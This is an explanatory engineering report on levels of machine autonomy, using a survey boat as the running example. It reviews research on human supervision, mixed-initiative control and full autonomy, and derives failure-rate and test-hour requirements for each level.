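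The harm appeared to be greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments crossed this boundary, but only two of them appear to have measured performance after a failure. The average tau for that measure was −0.90, but with so few experiments it is only weak evidence for preferring management by consent to management by exception.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports a comparison close to the one between consent and full automation. In the partly automated condition, a computer located and identified targets, but the pilot made the final decision to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Tracking errors were highest under manual control, so some automation helped. The result supports leaving the final decision to the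 pilot, although faster responses in a monitoring task don't show that pilots would catch a wrong target.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared automation that supports analysis with automation that takes action, using 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to stop aircraft from coming within 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six.

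Students who had been choosing the actions resolved the missed conflicts faster than those whose automation had been acting for them. In both groups, people resolved fewer missed conflicts when their workload was higher than their own average or when they were more tired. They caught more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual, although Griffiths and colleagues found in an earlier experiment that rising trust slowed people down. A company that measures its supervisors' trust therefore could not assume that less trust is safer.

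The six failures came in three half-hour sessions, or one every 15 minutes on average. Someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for a failure, and so gets far less practice and has far less reason to expect one. However, professional controllers have years of training, while the students had less than two hours on this simulator before the main sessions. These differences could push the result in opposite directions, so the experiment cannot show how a professional would do.

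Research on cars has produced less consistent results, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to undertake a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. Some earlier studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

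Taking control from an automated system is a separate problem from monitoring it. Frizell and Weir (2024) argue in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* that automation tends to fail quickly and in complicated situations, so a person has to take control at short notice and at the worst time. On a warship, battle damage may force the takeover. The person may also be out of practice, because a system that rarely fails gives its operators little chance to use their skills. Frizell and Weir base their argument on human factors reasoning and comparisons with cars, not on a new experiment.

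Frizell and Weir contrast sudden takeovers with planned ones. A machine that can predict when it will reach the edge of its approved area can warn the person in advance, and stop somewhere safe if nobody is ready. They consider this practical for cars but much harder for warships, because attacks are unpredictable. They advise designers to avoid, where possible, putting a machine in control with a person only monitoring it. That would exclude many systems at level 3 of the six-level scale, but not those in which the supervisor regularly plans, decides and gives directions.

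### Results from realistic control rooms

The main challenge to the lumberjack effect comes from Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear power plant control rooms. In *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included anyone other than students. Two of those four tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that the degree of automation affected it.

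This is a fair objection to applying the averages to professionals, but it does not show that professionals are immune. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people performed after the automation failed. That experiment found no effect, but one experiment is little evidence either way.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also reanalysed four earlier studies in nuclear plant simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of events, and experts narrowed these to 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded from these cases that the expected decline in performance was absent. The operators' task was closer to human supervision than most laboratory tasks are, but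 the study was exploratory and was not designed to compare high and low automation.

In a 2002 experiment, automating the procedures that operators follow made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on their awareness, their workload or their performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, not licensed operators working in crews, so the objection about unrealistic participants partly applies to this experiment too.

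In a further experiment, licensed crews in a full simulator worked through procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. This experiment became the main evidence in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction, and their performance after a failure did not get significantly worse. Jamieson and Skraaning reported a large effect on awareness, but it was only just significant (*p* = 0.05). In their own ratings, however, the operators reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, and this result was statistically stronger.

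Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the simulated failure, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the software that guided the crew through the procedures kept working. Better software could well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also objected that the awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, not what the current values were. They added that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference, and that the experiment did not measure routine performance.

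The objection about the valve is the most important for human-supervised machines. A boat's supervisor may have to deal with a broken propeller while the navigation software works normally, or with navigation software that is steering towards a rock without signalling a problem. The nuclear experiment is evidence about the first situation, and gives little reason to expect a supervisor to catch errors in the navigation software. The laboratory experiments that do test such errors mostly used students and simple tasks, so trained supervisors may do better or worse than the results suggest. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work.

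### Counting a supervisor as a safeguard

To calculate how often the whole system fails dangerously, a safety engineer needs the probability that a particular supervisor will catch a particular failure in time. The research does not provide a general figure. It would be wrong to assume that supervisors always catch failures because the machine is at level 3, or that they never do.

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a pilot may not count as protection against a fault: the pilot may have too little time to respond, may not know enough about the situation, or may have lost the necessary skill. The paper discusses electric aircraft that take off vertically, some of which depend on software to control several rotors at once. If that software fails completely, it is unclear whether even an alert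 pilot could save the aircraft.

Even a supervisor who meets all three conditions will miss some problems. Neogi and colleagues describe computer simulations of a drone delivery service with five electric vehicles and 60 flights in a day. One vehicle had a failing battery, and none of the monitoring schemes detected it perfectly. Accuracy depended on when someone checked and who had the relevant information. The simulations modelled the work and did not test real people, so boredom and misplaced trust did not cause the errors. Checking also took effort, and in busy periods the simulated team could postpone a check until it was too late to help.

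Neogi and colleagues note that the psychologist Paul Fitts's much-cited 1951 report described people as poor *passive* monitors, not as poor monitors in general. Designers can therefore help supervisors catch problems by having them regularly approve plans or compare the boat's position with a second source. That source should be independent, because if the boat's navigation software and the supervisor's map use the same faulty position signal, both will show the boat in safe water.

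An owner who wants to rely on a supervisor should test the people who will do the job, on the equipment they will use, with failures they do not expect. The tests should include failures of the automation itself and take place both at the start of a shift and late in it. A small test leaves much uncertainty. If eight crews each face one failure and all catch it, the chance of a miss could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level.

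It is safer to let the machine handle the dangers its designers can foresee and leave the rest to the supervisor. For example, the survey boat could stop and hold its position whenever two independent position sensors disagree, without waiting for anyone on shore. People remain valuable for problems nobody planned for. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major aviation incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. Because the study covered only successes, it cannot show how often pilots fail, but it does show that removing the supervisor would also remove a safeguard that designers do not yet know how to replace.

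## Mixed-initiative and fully autonomous systems

Under mixed initiative (level 4), both the person and the machine may start actions or take control. The survey boat could leave its line to look at a wreck. It could also take the helm from an operator who was about to steer into a wreck, and the operator could take it back.

A boat is more likely to conflict with its operator when it takes over control than when it starts an action on its own. Taking the helm replaces the operator in something the operator is already doing, while visiting a wreck on its own initiative adds to the work the operator has assigned.

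In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin define an initiative as any element of a mission, from control of the motors to the choice of goals. They call an initiative mixed only if the person and the robot each have the authority to seize it from the other. Many robots that their designers describe as mixed-initiative don't meet this definition, because the person can take control from the robot but not the reverse. A robot that can only stop and ask for help doesn't meet it either, because it gives up control but never takes it.

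Jiang and Arkin measure how much control the operator and the machine share by dividing a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, then counting the phases that both may control. If only the operator chooses the survey area, but both may plan the survey lines and steer the boat, the count is two. The count gives each phase equal weight, although a boat that may change its own goals has far more control over the mission than one that may only steer.

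### Adjustable and adaptive autonomy

Many machines can change their level of autonomy during a job. *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009) distinguishes three arrangements by who may change the level.

| Arrangement | Who may change the level | On the survey boat |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable autonomy | Only the person | The operator switches between joystick and autopilot |
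| Adaptive autonomy | Only the machine | The software engages the autopilot when the operator stops steering, and hands back the joystick when the position signal becomes unreliable |
| Mixed initiative | Either | Both of the above |

Adjustable autonomy is a way of moving between levels and has no level of its own. A boat with a joystick and an autopilot is at level 0 when the operator chooses the joystick and at level 2 when the operator chooses the autopilot.

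Adaptive autonomy fits the six levels less well. According to Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), adaptive systems track their users, the current task and the surroundings, and often change their behaviour without an explicit instruction. In the pure form, the person cannot reverse the change. The machine can then make changes that a level 3 machine cannot, but the arrangement is not mixed-initiative because the person can no longer make them.

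### What each side must know, and who wins

An operator who shares control with a machine has to know which of them is steering, what the machine's current goal is and why it has just taken over. The machine needs information about the operator's goal and about whether the operator is busy, tired or absent. If a boat is standing still, for example, its operator may have left the desk or may have stopped it on purpose to look at something. These cases call for different responses, but the boat's speed and position alone can't distinguish them.

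Jiang and Arkin describe two ways to manage a handover. In explicit coordination, one side sends the other a warning, request or command. In implicit coordination, each side anticipates the other and adjusts without a message. Implicit coordination is faster, but it works only if both sides accurately understand the situation and each other's duties. Even professionals make mistakes in handovers. Jiang and Arkin cite a Florida man whose surgeons amputated the wrong leg after a miscommunication when one team handed him over to another.

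The two sides will sometimes want different things, and the level does not determine which of them prevails. Designers have several options:

- The latest command wins. This is simple, but the helm can pass back and forth.
- The person always wins. The boat may start a turn, but an operator looking at an old picture can cancel it and hit the ferry.
- The more urgent purpose wins. The boat prevails when it detects an imminent collision, and the operator prevails otherwise. This works only as well as the boat's collision detection.
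- Neither side wins until they have negotiated. The boat announces that it wants the helm, and the operator can refuse in the middle of a manoeuvre. Somebody has to set a time limit for the answer.

A contract for a level 4 boat should name the rule for each kind of action. This is engineering advice and does not come from a published requirement.

### A robot that can take the controls

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) tested the first of these rules with a small wheeled robot in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*. The operator could either drive the robot with a joypad (teleoperation, level 0) or click a point on a map and have the robot drive itself there (autonomy, level 2). Both the operator and a control program could switch between these settings at any time.

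The program had to judge when whoever was driving was doing badly. A route planner, working from a map without unexpected obstacles, calculated how fast the robot should ideally be moving towards its goal. The program subtracted the robot's actual speed to get an error *e*, and smoothed it over time:

*E*ₜ = *αe*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*E*ₜ₋₁

A small *α* gives each new reading little weight, so brief errors have little effect. Chiou and colleagues replayed recordings of earlier operators and chose the values that best reproduced when those people had switched, which were *α* = 0.06 and a switching threshold of 0.07 metres per second. If the robot gets stuck, the program registers its largest error, 0.1 metres per second. Starting from zero, *E* reaches only 0.027 after five updates and passes the threshold at the twentieth.

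In a pilot test, this version switched too often. The researchers replaced the fixed threshold with fuzzy logic, which sorts the error into overlapping grades of small, medium and large. They also prevented the program from switching while the robot was reversing, because the driver was probably backing out of trouble.

The first experiment used a simulated robot in a maze-like arena measuring 11 by 13.5 metres. Sixteen people, mostly male students in their early twenties, drove it from one end to the other and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner worsened the robot's own driving. In another, the operator had to compare pairs of rotated objects on ten cards, which left little attention for driving. Each person did one run in which only the program could switch control between operator and robot, and one in which either the program or the operator could. The researchers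 compared these runs with the same people's results from a study seven months earlier, in which only the operator could switch.

In the second experiment, twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part in the first, used a real robot to search three areas on a floor of a university building for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. After searching each area, the operator marked the finds on a paper floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disturbed the laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

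The workload scores below come from a standard questionnaire, on which a higher score means a harder task. All figures are averages per run.

| Arrangement | Time (seconds) | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulated robot* | | | |
| Only the operator switches | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Only the program switches | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Either switches | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| *Real robot* | | | |
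| Teleoperation only | 366.3 | 38.9 | none |
| Only the operator switches | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Either switches | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 |

In the simulation, mixed initiative was fastest, and all three differences in time were statistically significant. The number of collisions did not differ significantly. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement over the operator-only runs, which always came first. On average, the program made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in the mixed runs, and it made none for four of the sixteen people. Its presence may still have helped. One participant remarked that, with the robot neglected, "at least it will do something meaningful".

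The comparison between the two newer arrangements is fairer because the researchers varied their order. Operators finished 18 seconds sooner when they could also switch than when they had to accept the program's choices. This is evidence for letting the person switch, but it is weaker evidence for letting the machine switch too.

The experiment with the real robot tested that benefit more directly, because all the runs took place in one study, in varied order. Runs in which only the operator could switch modes were significantly faster than runs limited to teleoperation. Mixed-initiative runs fell between the two in speed and did not differ significantly from either. With twelve participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

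Chiou and colleagues blame struggles for control between the operator and the program. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or took time to squeeze past the box. The program had no information about these aims. It detected only that the robot was not approaching its goal, so it switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. After each switch, the program had to wait a couple of seconds before it could act again, but the manoeuvres took longer than that. Participants generally trusted the program but found it intrusive at times.

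The number of switches fits this explanation. The mixed runs had 6 more switches than the operator-only runs, and the program made 3.4 per run. If operators had reversed all of those, the total would have risen by 6.8. The match is only suggestive, because nobody counted the reversals. Runs with more switches by the program also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), but the program may have switched more often for people who were already struggling.

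*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a later switcher that also uses information about the operator, which the earlier program lacked. The paper reports fewer conflicts for control and fewer collisions.

### Two hundred searchers

Hardin and Goodrich compared all three arrangements in a simulated wilderness search. One operator managed 200 robots searching for five missing people, each surrounded by ten items from a backpack. The robots also found irrelevant objects, and the operator had to sort the finds.

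Under adaptive autonomy, the person only sorted. The searchers chose their own areas, and some began a finer search whenever the person confirmed a backpack item. Under adjustable autonomy, the person chose the searchers' areas or allowed them to choose. Under mixed initiative, the searchers followed assignments but picked a new area when they finished and started finer searches on their own.

The first experiment, with 12 people, varied the number of irrelevant objects. Adding more made sorting take longer but hardly changed the main results. In the second, 18 people worked with slower searchers that were more likely to miss things, which made human judgement more important. Half the conditions included a map that shaded the areas where the missing people were likely to be.

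Mixed initiative gave the highest estimated probability of success, about 57%, followed by adjustable and then adaptive autonomy. Mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy tied for the most people found. Adaptive searchers covered almost 90% of the ground, against 63% under mixed initiative and less than 55% under adjustable autonomy, but they spent much of their effort in the wrong places. Adjustable searchers sat idle 18% of the time, waiting for orders. Their supervisors took 923 time steps on average to sort each find, against 550 under mixed initiative.

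Mixed initiative's main advantage over adjustable autonomy was therefore that it reduced the supervisor's workload. Hardin and Goodrich thought it would work in other tasks only if the person and the machines have complementary abilities, the machines can make progress without waiting for a person, and the person can quickly understand and direct many machines. The shaded map made little difference to most results, perhaps because supervisors used it to send searchers on long journeys when others were closer.

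These searchers mostly used the power to start actions, whereas the program in the robot experiments used the power to take over. This difference may be why the searchers caused no comparable struggle. A supervisor who disagreed with one searcher could redirect it while the other 199 carried on, but the operator and program in the robot experiments shared a single robot. Two studies with such different tasks cannot confirm this explanation. Still, a designer who wants some of the benefit of level 4 at less risk could let a machine start actions before letting it take control from a person.

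### Does mixed initiative rank above supervision?

Mixed initiative describes how a person and a machine share control, so it is not obviously a higher degree of autonomy than human supervision. The wheeled robot, for example, could take control from its operator, which is a level 4 ability, but could then only drive to a point the operator had chosen. A level 3 survey boat can plan a whole survey and needs far less from people, so it would be strange to rank the robot above it.

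*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The collaborator, who shares the work with the agent, is at the second level, while the approver is at the fourth because the agent does more by itself. The Alliance for Coastal Technologies' *Autonomous Surface Vehicle Workshop Report* proposes five levels of autonomy for crewless boats and a separate set of three levels of supervision, so the human role can change without changing the boat's autonomy level.

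The six-level scale can be read as ranking how much control people have handed over. At level 3, a supervisor has handed over the tasks but is still the only one who can add to them or change who is in charge. At level 4, the supervisor gives up that exclusive right. The machine also becomes less dependent on the person. If an operator faints, a machine with adjustable autonomy keeps waiting for a command, while a mixed-initiative machine can take over. Chiou and colleagues mention this advantage but did not test it in their experiments.

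The reply works only if a level 4 machine must also meet every requirement of level 3. The wheeled robot would then stay at level 0 or 2, depending on its setting, though it has the unusual ability to switch between them. A survey boat that plans its own work, starts new tasks and can take the helm would be at level 4. Treating the levels as cumulative is an interpretation, but without it, ranking level 4 above level 3 makes little sense. A buyer who wants the abilities of both levels should therefore ask for both, because a supplier could call a robot "mixed-initiative" even if it plans nothing.

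### Full autonomy and its conditions

A fully autonomous machine (level 5) can do the work it was designed for, under the conditions it was designed for, without human intervention. People may still watch it and keep the power to stop it, but the work must not depend on their doing so.

The National Research Council noted in its 2005 study that even highly autonomous systems need people to set high-level objectives, rules of engagement and operating limits, and to help with launch and recovery. For example, an owner who tells a boat to chart a bay and a crane driver who lowers it into the water are not intervening in the survey. If the manufacturer had designed the boat to launch itself, using the crane would count as an intervention. The list of activities a system is designed to perform therefore matters as much as the list of conditions it is designed for.

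NIST calls an operation "autonomous" if the machine receives a mission and accomplishes it with or without further human interaction. "Fully autonomous" is a stricter term for a mode in which the machine must finish the mission without human intervention. A boat that requests human advice ten times a day could be autonomous, but not fully autonomous.

Almost any machine would be fully autonomous under narrow enough conditions. The simplest autopilot could complete its work on a calm, windless lake with no other boats. A claim of level 5 is therefore informative only if the manufacturer also states the activities and conditions it covers.

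Two further requirements follow from the definition by engineering reasoning. Since nobody has to be watching, the machine must detect for itself when it is leaving its operating conditions. It must also provide its own fallback, which changes what testers have to prove.

Some limits are easy to detect. A boat can measure its distance from shore by satellite and estimate wave height from its own motion. "Moderate traffic" is harder to detect, because a boat whose sensors miss half the vessels around it will underestimate the traffic. Designers should therefore express limits in quantities the machine can measure, and allow for measurement error.

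The machine must also act before it reaches the limit. If *H* is the highest wave the boat can safely handle, *r* is the fastest rate at which waves are likely to grow and *t* is the time it takes to reach shelter, the boat should turn back when the waves reach

*H* − *rt*

If a boat's limit is 2-metre waves, the waves are growing by 0.3 metres an hour and the trip home takes two hours, the boat should turn back when they reach 1.4 metres. If it waited until they reached 2 metres, it would spend the whole trip home outside its operating conditions.

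Faults inside the machine need similar checks. ACT explains that in the *Workshop Report*'s "advanced autonomy", the boat compares its response to each control action with a model of the expected response, and acts when they differ. If full throttle produces only a third of the expected speed, weed may have fouled the propeller. According to ACT, a boat might act by itself, for example, by sounding five blasts of its whistle after losing propulsion, or by mooring at anchor or at a pier.

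A fallback has to work in worse conditions than the job itself. Anchoring is a reasonable response to engine failure in light wind, but an autonomous boat may need it most in a gale, when the anchor could drag. The manufacturer should state a separate, wider range of conditions for the fallback. The fallback can include calling the owner, provided the boat stays safe if nobody answers.

### A washing machine

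A washing machine seems to meet the definition of level 5. Once someone has loaded it and chosen a programme, it fills, heats, washes, rinses and spins without help. If it detects an unbalanced load or a blocked drain, it stops and shows an error code. It does not load or empty itself, but it was not designed to do those tasks.

It fits level 2 equally well, since it runs a limited function after a person switches it on. The two definitions overlap for any machine with only one job, because that job is both a limited function and everything the machine was designed to do.

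The cumulative reading also resolves this case, because a machine must manage a range of tasks under general direction to get past level 2. A washing machine follows a fixed sequence, with small adjustments for weight or temperature, so it stays at level 2 however rarely it needs help. This agrees with the view of the 2003 workshop participants, who did not want washing machines to rank high.

Someone could instead accept level 5 and record the task's difficulty separately, as NIST's framework allows. That is consistent, but it gives a household appliance the same level as an aircraft that plans its own missions, and people who see only the number will misunderstand it. The phrase "autonomous robot" already causes similar confusion. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* points out that the phrase can mean a robot vacuum cleaner to one person and a science-fiction killer to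 another.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are harder to classify because they handle many tasks in traffic but sometimes rely on people for help. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, employs remote staff who respond to requests sent by the cars. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these staff provide guidance and do not drive the cars.

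The geographical limits of the service do not rule out level 5, because the six-level scale includes such limits in its top level. On the driving scale, as summarised in RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a Level 4 car drives itself only in limited areas or circumstances, while a Level 5 car has no such restriction. A taxi at Level 4 on the driving scale could therefore be at level 5 on the six-level scale. The passenger's choice of destination does not rule out level 5 either, since that is setting a goal.

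It is unclear whether a remote answer counts as human intervention. NIST defines intervention as an *unanticipated* human action or input required to complete a task. A company that hires staff to answer questions has anticipated that input, so it could argue that the answers are ordinary interaction. By that reasoning, any machine would count as fully autonomous if its owner planned for enough help. A more useful test is whether the car could finish the trip if nobody answered.

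A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came close to testing this. It knocked out many traffic lights, and some Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to the company's account, published that month, the cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

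Simple arithmetic shows how such a backlog can arise. If *N* cars each send *q* questions an hour and each answer takes *s* hours, the average number of staff needed is at least *Nqs*. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each send one question every five hours, and each answer takes one minute. Answering them would keep between three and four people busy. If a power cut made every car send a question every ten minutes, the work would occupy 100 people. A low rate of questions on a normal day is therefore poor evidence that a fleet can manage without its staff, because a power cut affects all the cars at once.

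The account suggests that the cars did most of the driving without help but relied on people for some of it. If a car was designed to operate at dark traffic signals but could not continue until someone answered, it was not at level 5. If dark signals were outside its designed operating conditions, it could still qualify, but only with a safe fallback. Stopping reduces the risk of a collision, but a car that blocks a junction can hold up an ambulance.

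The waiting car most closely matches NIST's version of "human-assisted", a machine that a person helps in the middle of a task. None of the lower levels describes it well, because remote staff do not direct its tasks or watch it continuously, as a level 3 supervisor would, or take over the driving, as a level 4 partner could. A regulator could ask the company to list the situations in which a car needs an answer, how often they occur and what the car does if no answer arrives. The company could test what happens without an answer by withholding answers on a closed course and recording how many cars finish their trips, how many stop, and where.

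## How a level sets design, reliability, availability and testing requirements

The definitions of the six levels specify who has to notice a failure and who has to respond to it, and many requirements follow from that. They give no figures for reliability, availability or test hours. The table below lists the design requirements for each level. These are inferred from the definitions by engineering reasoning and are not published requirements.

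| Level | Communication link | Display | Override | Limits on authority | Self-diagnosis | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Human-operated | Continuous, with little delay | A view good enough to steer by | An emergency stop | None, because the machine decides nothing | Warnings of faults and of a weak link | The operator; the motors stop if commands stop |
| 1. Human-assisted | As at level 0 | As at level 0, plus whether the assistance is working | A way to switch the assistance off, or a stated reason for having none | How far the machine may change a command | Detection of faults in the assistance | The operator, without assistance |
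| 2. Human-delegated | Continuous whenever the operator may have to take over | Which function is on and what it is doing | Immediate disengagement | One function, within set limits | Detection of faults in that function, with an alarm | The operator, who takes the function back |
| 3. Human-supervised | May drop out, but for less time than danger takes to develop | Plans, reasons, progress and alarms | Pause, redirect and recall | A list of tasks, areas and decisions that need consent | Checks on the equipment and on the progress of the plan | The supervisor, plus a holding action if nobody answers |
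| 4. Mixed-initiative | Fast enough for handovers in both directions | Who has control, the machine's current goal and why it took over | A rule for who prevails | What the machine may start and what it may take over | Checks on whether the machine is fit to take control and whether the operator is present | Whichever side is able to act |
| 5. Fully autonomous | None for the work itself | Reports for the owner | An optional stop | The operating conditions, which the machine enforces | Detection of dangerous faults and of approaching limits | The machine |

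Some requirements ease as the level rises. A survey boat at level 0 needs live video and quick commands, while a boat at level 5 can do its work with the radio off. Moving up the scale therefore shifts much of the cost from the radio to self-diagnosis. Level 4 is awkward because it needs both a responsive radio link and self-diagnosis, since control can pass to either the operator or the boat at any moment.

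A scale for space missions shows how self-diagnosis can grow with autonomy. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* sets out eleven levels for NASA spacecraft, based on NIST's framework. At level 1, the spacecraft runs built-in tests only before and after the flight. At level 2, it monitors its own health during the flight, but people on the ground make any new plan. At level 3, it diagnoses faults as they happen and can put itself into a safe mode, a preset state that protects it while people work out what to do. At level 4, it compensates for failures in its controls and manages its own resources.

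More self-diagnosis also brings more false alarms. Bajwa notes that the Kepler space telescope went into safe mode several times because of sensor noise. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting wider limits, or by making the software wait until a reading has stayed beyond its limit for some time. Both delay the response to a real fault. An unnecessary stop loses observing time for a telescope but may cause a collision for a boat in a shipping lane.

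Some failures have no fallback at any level. Engineers on the Cassini mission to Saturn accepted a list of single failures that could end the mission, including a burst fuel tank, because large design margins made them unlikely. The designer of a level 5 boat would need a similar list that explains why each failure is unlikely enough to accept.

The fallback changes most between the lower and upper levels. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) studied airliners that might fly with fewer pilots. They point out that aircraft safety assurance largely assumes it is safe to disconnect the automation and return control to the pilot. Automation that can rely on this may be "fail-stop", meaning it switches itself off when something goes wrong. With fewer people to take over, it has to be "fail-operational" and keep working after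 a fault.

Fail-operational equipment also has to work for longer. According to Alves and colleagues, engineers often assume that a critical failure matters only during a few minutes of the flight, such as the landing. If a system fails dangerously once in a million hours, the chance of a dangerous failure is 1 in 20 million during a three-minute landing, but 1 in 100,000 over a ten-hour flight. Making the same system responsible for the whole flight therefore makes a dangerous failure 200 times as likely.

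Alves and colleagues add that a system without a ready pilot must "never give up", even in conditions for which nobody could certify it. Their example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The recommended procedure for pilots is then to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust constant. Software could do the same, but nobody could certify this as safe. A level 5 boat likewise needs a last resort for situations its designers did not foresee.

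### From human fallback to a failure rate

A dangerous failure is one that causes an accident unless someone or something intervenes in time. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures to expect per hour. If a person catches a share *c* of them, the share that gets through is 1 − *c*, so the accident rate is

λ(1 − *c*)

An owner who has decided on an acceptable accident rate *A* can turn this round to find the highest failure rate the machine may have:

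λ = *A*/(1 − *c*)

Suppose the owner of the survey boat accepts one accident per million hours. If a person catches 99% of dangerous failures, the boat can be allowed one such failure every 10,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour). If the person catches 90%, the limit is one every 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵). Without any human fallback, it is one every million hours (10⁻⁶), so the boat must be a hundred times more reliable than when a person catches 99%.

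These three cases do not correspond to three levels. Level 5 fixes *c* at zero, because the work must not depend on anyone watching, but two boats at level 3 can have very different values of *c*, depending on their supervisors and displays. The level identifies whose performance matters, and someone then has to measure that performance.

The formula also leaves out accidents that people cause. An operator may steer a boat with no faults onto a rock, and a supervisor may cancel a turn that would have avoided a ferry. If people cause *h* accidents per hour, the total accident rate is λ(1 − *c*) + *h*. At levels 0 and 1, *h* is likely to be the larger term, because a person makes nearly all the decisions. A boat at a higher level can therefore be safer overall even if its equipment fails more often.

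The acceptable accident rate depends on the consequences of failure, not on the level. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its requirements for air traffic control equipment on those consequences. Its *Reliability, Maintainability, and Availability (RMA) Handbook* (2008), which is guidance and not a binding requirement, sorts services into three categories. Losing a "safety-critical" service would create an unacceptable hazard, losing an "efficiency-critical" one could cause delays across the system, and losing an "essential" one would have only local effects. By the same reasoning, a level 5 model boat on a pond can have a much looser target than a level 2 autopilot on an oil tanker.

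A tester has to know whose response *c* describes, and a well-written level definition specifies this. Some testers nevertheless see no use for levels. In *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a handbook for the US Air Force, Livermore and Leonard (2020) call arguing about levels "unhelpful and counter-productive" to testing. They attach autonomy to particular tasks over a limited time, not to whole systems. The formula partly supports them, because a tester can calculate λ from *A* and *c* without knowing the level.

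Machines at the same level can also differ greatly in how well they work. Gyagenda and Roth (2023) make this objection to the SAE driving levels in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, and propose measuring reliability and responsiveness separately. Their "reliability" is the variance the task permits divided by the variance the machine achieves, or zero if the machine exceeds the permitted variance. For example, a car that must stay within 4% of the lane width faces a stricter test than one that may stray by 20%, although both do the same task at the same level. This score measures precision and cannot replace λ, because a boat can hold its line to within a few centimetres for months and then lose its steering.

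### How many hours of testing

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−λ*T*). The FAA uses the same formula for reliability, with λ written as one divided by the mean time between failures.

A tester wants a boat that is too dangerous to have little chance of passing. Suppose a boat's true failure rate is exactly at the limit λ. It would complete *T* hours without a failure with probability e^(−λ*T*), and a worse boat would do so less often. For a test with confidence *C*, this probability must be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

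*T* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test takes about three times the permitted average time between failures.

| Share of dangerous failures that a person catches | Permitted rate of dangerous failures | Failure-free test time at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10⁻⁴ per hour | about 30,000 hours |
| 90% | 10⁻⁵ per hour | about 300,000 hours |
| None | 10⁻⁶ per hour | about 3 million hours |

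One boat running day and night would need almost three and a half years for the shortest of these tests and more than three centuries for the longest. A hundred boats could finish the longest in about three and a half years, if none had a dangerous failure.

A confidence of 95% means that a boat exactly at the permitted failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a boat that passes has a 95% chance of being safe enough. A boat with half the permitted failure rate would still pass only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would pass 74% of the time. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a boat much better than the requirement.

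A test plan can allow for a failure if it also requires more hours. Allowing one failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the 300,000-hour test grows to about 474,000 hours. The tester must choose this rule before the test starts, because extending a failed test until the numbers look acceptable gives dangerous boats extra chances to pass.

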